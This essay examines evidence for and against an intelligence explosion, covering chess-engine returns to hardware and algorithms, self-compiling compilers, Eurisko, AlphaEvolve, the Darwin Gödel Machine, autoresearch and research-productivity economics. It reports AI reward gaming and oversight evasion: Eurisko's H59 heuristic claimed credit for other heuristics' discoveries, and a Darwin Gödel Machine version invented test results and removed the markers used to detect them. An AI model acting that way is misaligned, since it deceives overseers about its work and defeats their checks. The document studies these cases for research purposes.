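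An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is higher than the chance of winning. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) analysed 7.7 million tournament games. Players rated about 2,500 who had White against players rated about 2,300 won 69.3% of the games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, which comes to 78 points per hundred games. The formula gives 76, and White's advantage of moving first helps explain the difference.

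Only differences between ratings mean anything. If everyone in a group gained 500 points, the predicted results of their games would stay the same, so we can't directly compare ratings from groups that never play each other. The same difference can also correspond to slightly different results in different groups. Berg found in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that weaker human players do a little better against stronger ones than the formula predicts, while weaker programs do a little worse against stronger programs.

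A traditional chess program looks ahead through sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, then estimates how good the resulting positions are. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead (one by each side) means examining about 1,200 positions. Looking four ahead means 1.5 million, and looking twelve ahead means more than a billion billion. Programs avoid most of this work. As *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) explains, they stop exploring a line of play once they have found a better alternative. The work then grows more slowly with depth, but still exponentially.

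Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still needed far more computation for each extra move it looked ahead. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second and could look about 12.2 moves ahead in three minutes, counting each side's moves separately. That is about 23 billion positions, as if each extra move multiplied the work by seven. At that rate, looking one move further would have taken about 21 minutes.

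### More computing power or better programs?

The 2013 report cited two facts about chess programs that seem to support opposite conclusions. Exponentially more computing power lets a fixed program search only linearly deeper, which seems to raise its Elo rating only linearly. Yet programs had recently improved much faster than the computers they ran on. Yudkowsky gave Deep Blue a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) a second, and Deep Rybka 3, a commercial program on an ordinary PC, a rating of 3,202 on 2.4 billion.

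Someone who expects an intelligence fizzle can point to the linear gains, which are the logarithmic returns that the fizzle argument assumes. A defender of the explosion can answer that a self-improving AI could look for better algorithms, as chess programmers had done with far less money than Intel spent on better chips. Yudkowsky thought both facts were true and described returns on different investments. He proposed modelling chess strength as a function of computing power and the total time engineers had spent on the programs.

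His comparison of Deep Blue and Rybka has several problems, but Rybka's rating is sound. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) puts it at 3,194 after 1,371 games, with a margin of about 22 points. But the figure of 2.4 billion is the PC processor's clock speed, 2.4 GHz, not a count of floating-point operations. The processor had four cores, each able to do several operations per clock tick, so it could do tens of billions a second. By that measure, Rybka's PC was faster than Deep Blue, not five times slower.

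Floating-point operations are also a poor measure of Deep Blue, because 480 specialized chess chips did most of its searching. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, but the figure of 11.8 billion does not include this work.

Deep Blue's rating is little more than a guess. Campbell and colleagues describe only six match games by the full 1997 machine, all against Kasparov, whom it beat 3.5 to 2.5. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating 58 points above his, or about 2,900. The estimate would fall to Kasparov's own rating if Deep Blue had drawn one of the games it won, and rise to 120 points above his if it had drawn the game it lost. Rybka earned its rating mainly against other programs, so the 500-point gap between the two is not reliable.

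The Swedish list that Rybka's rating comes from offers a cleaner test because it includes many programs on the same PC. On that machine, Deep Fritz 8 is rated 2,900, the later Deep Rybka 3 is rated 3,194, and Stockfish 9, a free program from 2018, is rated 3,444. Better software added 544 points with no change of hardware. Banks reports a larger gain in *Progress over the last 18 years*, about 950 points between a leading amateur program of 2006 and a recent version of Stockfish on a single processor.

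The list also shows how much a single program gains from faster hardware. Moving Deep Rybka 3 from an older PC with a single 1.2 GHz core to the four-core PC gave it eight times as many clock cycles but only 122 more points. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reported a gain of 166 points from the same change for another program, Fritz 11. Each doubling of computing power thus added about 40 to 55 points. This evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky's two claims much better than it supports his example for them.

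### Do the returns diminish?

The answer depends partly on how performance is measured. Suppose that every doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points, and that searching one move deeper always takes seven times as much computing power. A program that starts as strong as its opponent would then improve as follows.

| Computing power | Elo gain | Odds against the opponent | Expected score | Extra moves of depth |
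|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2× | 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% | 0.4 |
| 32× | 250 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% | 1.8 |
| 1,024× | 500 | 17.8 to 1 | 95% | 3.6 |

Elo and depth grow by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing power, so they are logarithmic in it. The odds are multiplied by a fixed factor with each doubling, so they grow as roughly the 0.4th power of computing power. The expected score can never exceed 100%, so its gains shrink towards zero. All four columns describe the same program, but its rate of improvement depends on the measure, which illustrates Chalmers's point about rescaled measures of intelligence.

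Economic value could follow yet another curve. A company that wants to sell the world's strongest chess program might value a 20-point lead highly. An amateur who wants help finding mistakes can use any program far above human level, and would gain almost nothing from another 500 points. What matters for an intelligence explosion is how much each gain helps to produce the next one, which chess ratings don't measure.

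The gains are not linear, even on the Elo scale. In self-play tests of Stockfish 8, doubling the number of positions it could search added about 300 points at very low speeds but only about 30 at very high speeds. So the figure of 50 points per doubling is only a rough average for the speeds at which people normally run these programs.

One likely reason is that no program can play better than perfectly, and perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. Berg found that equally rated programs drew 46% of their games at ratings near 2,900, the bottom of his sample, and up to 84% at higher ratings. When two programs both make almost no losing mistakes, searching deeper does little to help one beat the other.

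The Swedish list fits this explanation. It includes twelve programs on both Rybka's PC and a newer, faster one. On average, the three strongest programs gained only 25 points from the faster machine, while the other nine gained 52. This evidence is only suggestive, because the margins of error on individual ratings are mostly between 20 and 45 points.

Shrinking returns near perfect play in chess are weak evidence about work such as designing drugs or computer chips, where nobody is close to perfection. But chess and Go could also make progress look easier than it is in research, because a program can generate all the practice it needs, while a researcher may not know for years whether an idea was good.

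A more basic problem with using chess as evidence about self-improvement is that people wrote the better algorithms. Rybka's skill at chess did not help its programmer write code, so the record shows what human effort achieved, not what happens when a program's gains go back into improving it.

### New programs on old computers

A fairer version of the Deep Blue comparison is to run a modern program at the speed of an old machine. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. He simulated 10,000 matches in which it played slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs, limiting the number of positions it could search in each game. He then used old speed tests to work out which computers could have searched that many positions.

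Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at full speed on modern hardware. At 68 million instructions per second, its rating dropped to 2,850, which Hippke took as Kasparov's level. A 1994 desktop PC with a 486 processor could run about 70 million per second, so with the right program, an ordinary computer might have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did. Hippke estimated that newer algorithms gave as much improvement as about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

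*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* puts Stockfish 8 at 10 to 100 million positions a second on a modern PC. If its speed falls in proportion to the processor's, it would examine about 7,000 to 70,000 positions a second on the 486. By this rough estimate, Deep Blue examined at least 1,800 times as many positions a second to reach a similar level of play.

Hippke thought his estimates of computing power could be off by 20%, but certainly not by as much as 50%, which hardly matters for a factor of 100 or more. A larger concern is that he gave the program the same amount of memory at every speed, which is unrealistic for a PC from 1994. The advantage of modern algorithms also shrank on even slower machines, where, he said, "you can't do very much, no matter what algorithm you have".

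In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano suggested also testing how well old programs do on new hardware. He warned against comparing an expensive old machine with a cheap modern one, as comparisons of Deep Blue with Rybka do.

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) took up the suggestion. His attempt with Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, failed because modern Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This showed that Stockfish was much stronger, but the Elo formula can't measure the gap without at least a few draws or losses.

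He had more success with two versions of Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, the speed of a good PC running Stockfish rose only about eightfold. Giving the old version eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points, or 63 per doubling.

How much of the total progress this explains depends on which ratings we use. The two versions were 379 points apart on a list that includes many different programs, but 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of the program play one another. Hardware therefore accounts for 30% to 50% of the improvement, and better algorithms for the rest. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but expected slower games to give similar results.

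### Programs that learn to judge positions

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also played chess. Earlier chess programs judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero used a neural network that had learned from games against itself, and it beat Stockfish 8 while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. In 2020, Stockfish added a neural network much smaller than AlphaZero's and became much stronger.

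This seems to support Yudkowsky's view that quality matters more than quantity, but improving quality took a lot of computing power. AlphaZero generated its training games on thousands of specialized processors. Blass (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, quotes another enthusiast who asks whether such advances count as software or hardware, since neural networks needed powerful graphics processors to reach their potential in chess. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor. Some neural networks are too large to run on old machines at all. Because an algorithm that is better on a new computer can be worse on an old one, we can't always divide progress between software and hardware.

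AlphaZero also came closer to reinvesting its gains than earlier chess programs had. As it got stronger, its games became better training material, which made it stronger still. But its progress slowed as training went on, and it never improved the learning method its programmers had given it. Its success shows that a feedback loop can take a program from random moves to a level above the best human players in hours, but not what would happen if the program could also redesign the loop.

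### Returns to research on Stockfish

None of these experiments measures how much research the better algorithms took. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024) tried to estimate this for Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, using the growth law described earlier. That law predicts runaway gains only if r, the ratio of λ (the response to extra research) to β (the growing difficulty of further progress), exceeds one.

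To measure the program's efficiency, they converted its Elo gains into the computing power that would have produced the same gains, counting 99 points as one doubling of computing power. That is well above Hippke's 63, but the figure comes from Stockfish's own tests, and games between versions of one program exaggerate differences. Multiplying 99 by 379/631 to correct for this gives about 60.

They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that checks whether proposed changes make Stockfish stronger. They then estimated the values of λ and β that best fit 255 measurements of efficiency. Their statistical model allowed for sudden jumps as well as steady progress, because the introduction of the neural network in 2020 could otherwise have distorted the result.

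The best estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which makes r about 0.83. The standard error of r is 0.15, so a value of one is only slightly more than one standard error away, and the data are consistent with returns large enough for a runaway. Even if the estimate is exactly right, progress would slow gradually. If Stockfish's efficiency gains had increased the research effort in proportion, each doubling of efficiency would have taken about 6% longer than the last, and the tenth would have taken 1.7 times as long as the first.

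A simpler method gives a very different r of 2.4. It divides the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency, 55% a year, by the growth rate of the number of tests, 23% a year. This method works when both quantities have been growing steadily for long enough, but it can fail badly otherwise. For example, if the number of tests had stayed constant while Stockfish kept improving, the method would have given infinite returns.

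Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that more testing was associated with faster progress, but they could not establish that the testing caused it. Volunteers may offer more computer time when Stockfish is already improving quickly. The count of tests also leaves out work done elsewhere. The type of neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020, for instance, came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

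They made rougher estimates for four other kinds of software, measuring research effort by the number of people publishing papers on each.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solving logical formulas (SAT solvers) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
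| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four estimates are above one, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one. For each field, there was only one figure for progress over the whole period, so the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions and on whether the number of authors is a good measure of effort. The estimate for Stockfish rests on much better data, but it concerns a program that only plays chess and does none of the research that improves it.

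## Why did self-optimizing compilers and Eurisko not improve without limit?

Some software, unlike chess programs, works on software, including itself. Compilers that translate their own code have existed since the early 1960s. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on Eurisko, a program that could edit the rules it used for editing its rules. Neither led to an intelligence explosion, so a sceptic can fairly ask why a future self-improving AI should.

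### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also tries to make the translated program fast. For example, it moves a calculation out of a loop if the answer never changes, and removes code whose results are never used. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate and optimize its own source code.

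For example, the standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, has three stages, each starting from the same source code.

1. An older compiler already on the computer translates the source. The result uses GCC's methods, but it may run slowly because the older compiler produced its machine code.
2. The stage 1 compiler translates the source again. The result is a copy of GCC that GCC has optimized.
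3. The stage 2 compiler translates the source once more.

The build then compares the output of stages 2 and 3. They must match, and a difference usually means there is a bug. A compiler's output depends on its methods and on the source it reads, not on how fast it runs. The stage 1 and stage 2 compilers apply the same methods to the same source, so they produce the same machine code.

Suppose the optimized code GCC produces runs twice as fast as the older compiler's. If the stage 1 compiler needs ten minutes to translate the source, the stage 2 compiler needs five. The stage 3 compiler is identical to the stage 2 compiler, so it and every later stage also need five. The extra speed produces no further improvement, so the multiplication factor k is zero after the first gain.

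Speed would help a compiler that searched for better machine code until its time ran out. But if each position in a program could hold any of 100 instructions, the compiler would have to be 100 times as fast to search all the sequences that are one instruction longer. The length of the sequences it could search would therefore grow only logarithmically with its speed, as in the fizzle scenario.

Yudkowsky agreed that repeatedly running an optimizing compiler on itself cannot start an intelligence explosion. The example shows that self-application alone is not enough, but it provides little evidence about a system that can improve its methods.

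### Proebsting's Law

People do invent better methods for compilers, and in 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting roughly estimated how much these had sped up programs. He assumed that optimization made typical programs run four times as fast, and that researchers had worked on it for 36 years. Better compilers had therefore doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. A Moore's Law doubling time of 18 months gives about a 4,000-fold increase over 18 years. According to *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), Proebsting suggested that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive.

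He also proposed a simple test, running a set of programs with the compiler's optimizations on and then off. Scott (2001) took up the proposal in *On Proebsting's Law*. The blog post *Proebsting's Law* reports that Scott's work supported the law, though Proebsting had probably been half joking.

A later check found even slower progress. In *How does clang 2.7 hold up in 2021?*, the programmer zeux compared a 2010 compiler with one about ten years newer. The newer compiler took about twice as long to compile code, and the code it produced usually ran 10% to 20% faster. Proebsting's Law predicts a speedup of nearly 50% over that period.

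These tests may understate the progress. Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) mentions that chip designers eventually build some optimizations into the hardware, so a comparison on one computer misses them. Better compilers also let people write code in convenient styles that used to be too slow. Even an improvement of 3% or 4% a year saves a great deal of time and energy across all the world's computers.

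Still, compilers have unusually little room to improve, because they have to preserve what a program does and can rarely replace a slow method with a fundamentally better one. Other software has improved much faster. The chess engine Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. So the slow progress of compilers is poor evidence about how much room AI software has to improve.

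### How Eurisko changed its own rules

Eurisko could change its methods. It grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician), which Johnson (1984) describes in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight".

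One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which took AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. But after about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to below 10%.

Lenat thought that AM was still using heuristics meant for sets after it had moved on to numbers, and it had no way to write new ones. When he added some by hand, the share of good concepts rose slightly. *EURISKO* (1983) explains that he therefore stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same form as every other concept. Each concept was a "unit", a record with labelled slots. A weapon's unit had slots for its range and damage, and a heuristic's unit had slots for when it applied and what it did. Units also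 had worth scores from 0 to 1,000, which rose or fell with experience.

Eurisko repeatedly chose a topic, took the most promising task from that topic's list, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant and recorded the results. Because heuristics were units too, one heuristic could score, copy or rewrite another.

Lenat gives the example of a heuristic called H12. A second heuristic was to generalize anything that had often worked, which included H12, and a third did this by changing an "and" in H12's conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never any more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against making that change in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each rule only some of the time and recorded how well the rule worked. Two of the rules, one in a modified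 form, became permanent. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, since Eurisko had become slightly better at changing its own heuristics.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous for winning a war game. In the 1981 Traveller tournament, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 features to choose, and the rules filled more than 100 pages. Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand, gave Eurisko a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, and let it modify the fleet and simulate battles. It ran for about 1,300 hours and, according to Johnson, simulated about 10,000 battles.

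Eurisko derived new heuristics from these battles. The most general was that the best choice was usually near an extreme but not at it. Its final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the fleet lost 50 ships while destroying all 20 of the enemy's, and Eurisko won the tournament easily.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. When a ship's crew took a hit, the rules cut the number of crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

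The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's designs were useless under the new rules, but its general heuristics still worked, and it quickly found another winning fleet. Johnson reports that the organizers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he won again, so he stopped entering. The second win is the best evidence that Eurisko's gains lasted, because what it learned in one year made the next year's problem easier.

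Lenat looked through Eurisko's results after every 12 hours or so of running, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, so a person was choosing which gains to reinvest. He divided the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, though this split is only his impression, and said that neither could have won alone.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko also learned to raise its scores without improving. One of its first new heuristics, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. The heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he put a small part of the program where they couldn't modify it. Another new heuristic recommended deleting all the heuristics that Eurisko had written, and by luck that heuristic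 was one of the first deleted.

Eurisko stored its own control loop as units so that it could rewrite the loop, but Lenat says that doing so "has always resulted in bugs". It also replaced a slow equality test with a faster one in various places in its code, which occasionally helped but mostly introduced errors. In elementary mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts. About 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none of those was a powerful heuristic specific to mathematics.

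Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that finding new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected, and that the choice of representation was crucial. Lenat's 1983 paper explains why. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics. The definition of a "set of sets", for instance, took about two lines, and replacing "set" with "list" gave a new definition that also made sense. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produced real mathematics, so AM could find good concepts without knowing much. But as its definitions grew to half a page, most changes produced nonsense.

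Lenat first wrote many heuristics as blocks of code more than a page long, and changes nearly always ruined them. He got better results by dividing the code among many specialized slots, which shrank the average piece from 60 lines to three. But a program that keeps discovering new things also needs new kinds of slots to describe them. Eurisko invented about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat considered inventing them one of the most important things the program could do, though it happened rarely.

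If this diagnosis is right, a self-improving program has to keep improving the language in which it describes itself, or its changes gradually stop being useful. This explanation of the stall is plausible, but Lenat derived it from the same few successes and failures it explains. He admitted that this was circular and that only further research could test the explanation.

Other researchers doubted that anyone could learn much from these programs as published. Ritchie and Hanna, in *AM* (1984), called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM's behavior a success but its method a failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it worked and why it stopped. Haase, in *Discovery Systems* (1987), noted that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM seemed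 to promise had not appeared.

For decades nobody could check, because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private and later said he had no copy. He died in August 2023. That November, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* finding both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old files. Another programmer, seveno4, published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on modern computers with almost no changes to the original. So Eurisko was a real, working program, which some had doubted. But according to the forum post *Eurisko lives*, the first release left out the Traveller material, which the people restoring the program promised to release later. Running the code also doesn't show how much Eurisko contributed and how much Lenat did. A better test would be to run it on a new game without human help, once with its ability to change heuristics and once without.

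### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky thought both cases fitted his theory. In his 2008 posts, he argued that Eurisko lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. It could change its heuristics, but the changes did not make it much better at finding new kinds of improvement. A compiler that optimizes itself has the same problem in an extreme form, because it runs faster afterward but is no better at finding new optimizations.

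Yudkowsky expected either a bottleneck or a breakthrough, with little in between, because of the multiplication factor k, the number of further units of improvement that each unit leads to. If k stays constant below one, an initial unit of improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − k) units, including itself.

| k | Total improvement from one initial unit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
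| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A system with a k of 0.5 only doubles the initial gain. For the total to level off at more than ten times the initial gain, k must be between 0.9 and 1. If k could be anywhere from zero to three, for example, few systems would have a k between 0.9 and 1.

This argument is weaker if k changes as a system improves. If the easy gains come first, k could start above one and then drop below it. The world economy is also a counterexample, because it has stayed in the middle range. Yudkowsky pointed out that people couldn't redesign their own brains, but this doesn't show that an AI would avoid that range.

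Hanson drew a different lesson from Eurisko in the 2008 debate, agreeing with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. According to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, people had to enter many new concepts and heuristics for every subject, which led Lenat to begin Cyc, an enormous hand-built database of common sense. On this view, Eurisko needed more knowledge rather than a better way to modify itself. Language models have since removed this particular obstacle by learning from text.

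### What would it take to start an explosion?

Yudkowsky thought that an explosion required much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any knowledge of computer science, by searching through an enormous number of organisms (10^30 to 10^40, by one estimate he cites). Human engineers search far fewer designs but choose them far more intelligently. An AI somewhere between the two might start an explosion where neither had, especially because it could use each improvement in its next search.

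He also described a possibility closer to the sceptics' view, in which an AI contributes almost nothing to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people. Similarly, mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice.

As an upper limit, he imagined an AI with John von Neumann's ability that could think faster than any human researcher and work on many problems in parallel. If even that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median estimate was that an intelligence explosion would need much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than this fast, parallel von Neumann. He said the estimate came mostly from ignorance, and the range is so wide that it rules out very little.

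Past failures lower the odds of an intelligence explosion a little. Yudkowsky pictured a frontier of processes that combine intelligence with search. A new AI crosses it if no earlier process was both as intelligent and as thorough in its search. Programmers had crossed this frontier many times without causing an explosion, so he applied Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. After 20 failures, the next crossing has about a 5% chance of causing an explosion, and there is a 49% chance that at least one of the next 20 will.

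This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but it treats all crossings as equally promising. A sceptic would say that they all failed because easy improvements run out, and that the next 20 will fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky would say that the earlier systems were too weak and that later ones are stronger. Both views predict that Eurisko would stall, so its failure does little to decide between them.

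A better test is to compare the points at which successive systems stall. If the sceptics are right, a more capable system might start from a higher level, but self-improvement should still multiply its capability by only a small factor. If Yudkowsky is right, that factor should grow as systems get more capable, and grow faster as k approaches one. A fair comparison has to hold computing power and human help constant, and use tasks that the system did not practise on. Otherwise a system could seem to improve itself when people were improving it, or when it had only found a way to claim unearned credit, as H59 did.

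### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent systems make this comparison easier because their developers have published more numbers than Lenat did. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to write and modify programs. An automatic test scores each program, and the best ones become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve improved the training process for the models it runs on. It sped up one of the basic calculations by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

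Those figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. The feedback is smaller still. If Google used the 1% it saved for more research, and research sped up in proportion, improvements that would have cut training time by another 1% would cut it by 1.01%, which is a k of 0.01. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said each round of feedback took months. AlphaEvolve can look for savings elsewhere, so its gains may add up, but the published results don't show them compounding.

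The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues also introduced in May 2025, changed itself more directly. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model combined with ordinary software that lets it read and edit files and run tests. The agent examines tasks it has failed and rewrites that software, and the new version attempts a set of coding tasks. The system keeps an archive of working versions instead of only the best one, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a better one.

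Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The researchers also ran a version in which the agent that made the changes never improved. That version did worse, which suggests that some of the gains compounded. Nobody made this kind of comparison with Eurisko.

But the language model stayed the same throughout. The agent learned to use it better, for instance by making several attempts at a problem and choosing among them, but a fixed model limits how far such gains can go. The agent's score rose in uneven steps and did not accelerate. It also repeated Eurisko's mistake when the researchers asked it to stop inventing the results of tests it had not run, and one version removed the markers they used to detect the invented results.

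In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple setup in which a coding agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that help. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The gains added up and carried over to a larger model. But the agent itself ran on a different model, much more capable than the one it was training, so the changes it found did not make it better at research.

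| System | Main gain | What stayed fixed | Did the gains compound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC compiling itself | One increase in speed | Its methods | No, they stopped after one step |
| Eurisko | Two tournament wins | A protected part of its code | A little, with Lenat's help, then levelled off |
| AlphaEvolve | 1% less training time for Gemini | The Gemini models during each search | Not measurably |
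| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Its language model | Partly, but without accelerating |
| autoresearch | 11% less training time for a small model | The agent and its language model | No, they added up but did not improve the agent |

The newer systems can do far more than Eurisko could, and they need less help while they run. But in every case the part most important for finding new improvements stayed fixed or changed only between versions. The percentages also measure different things, so the table can't show whether k is rising.

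A fuller test has to include the whole process of companies using their current models to develop the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback in this process is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

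## Do science and chip-making show that ideas get harder to find?

People were putting the gains from research back into research long before AI. Each generation of scientists starts with better theories and instruments than the last, and chip designers use computers to design chips. If this kind of reinvestment produced runaway growth by itself, a research community of constant size would make faster and faster progress. But in the industries that economists have measured most carefully, companies have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady.

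### Eighteen times as many researchers

The main evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* One of them is the Charles Jones whose 1995 model supplied the growth law. They treat growth as the product of two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so money spent on laboratory equipment counts too. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number. It stays constant if a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year.

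Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chip-making therefore halved roughly every ten years. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years. Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the paper reporting these figures was ostensibly a test of some growth models but became famous for this pattern.

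Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) questions whether it is fair to compare percentage growth with a headcount. The number of transistors on a chip and the number of people working on them both rose exponentially, so the figures need not show that research became less productive. If we count transistors added per year instead of percentage growth, the average chip researcher of 2014 was about 165,000 times as productive as one of 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions the benchmark.

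The benchmark is a sensible test of growth models in which a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed growth rate. Bloom and colleagues have good evidence against those models, but it doesn't show that progress must stop. The essay *Draft for comment* argues that harder ideas don't imply stagnation, and says that people outside academic economics have misread Bloom and colleagues' paper on this point.

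### Three million times as many transistors

In 2013, Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same industry. Intel had spent exponentially more money and researchers' time on each generation of chips, but the chips' performance had doubled faster than the spending. Carl Shulman illustrated the gap by noting that Intel would employ 343 million people if its workforce had grown as fast as its chips improved.

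Bloom and colleagues' figures support Yudkowsky here. Chip density doubled every two years for 43 years, growing about three-million-fold, while research effort grew only 18-fold. Effort doubled about every ten years, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. This makes r about 5 in the growth law, far above the threshold of one.

Both readings are correct because they concern different quantities. Research productivity falls whenever effort has to grow to keep the growth rate steady, while r depends on how much the technology improves as effort grows. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues put β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, at about 3. With λ = 1, that makes r about a third. For chips, r is 5, even though research productivity fell at a broadly similar rate.

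Yudkowsky's "fully naive" argument about researchers who run on the chips they improve ignored the growth of the research workforce. We can also use these figures to correct for that. Each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling also made the researchers think twice as fast, the next would take 1.14/2, or 0.57, times as long. Starting from two years, the doublings would take 24 months, 13.7, 7.9 and so on, adding up to 56 months. If chips had not been getting harder to improve, the total would be 48 months. The 18-fold fall in research productivity therefore delays this hypothetical runaway by only eight months.

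Actual chip-making would interfere much sooner, because much of the spending goes on equipment and trial production, which don't speed up when designers think faster.

Yudkowsky thought science as a whole showed much worse returns than chip-making. The number of papers published worldwide was doubling about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He cited the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that US productivity growth (economic growth not explained by extra labor or capital) had dropped from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards. Perhaps exponentially more science was producing a roughly constant amount of progress each year.

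Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that he suspected "social factors dilute average contributions" about as fast as new researchers arrive. He also gave the less cynical explanation that later science is harder.

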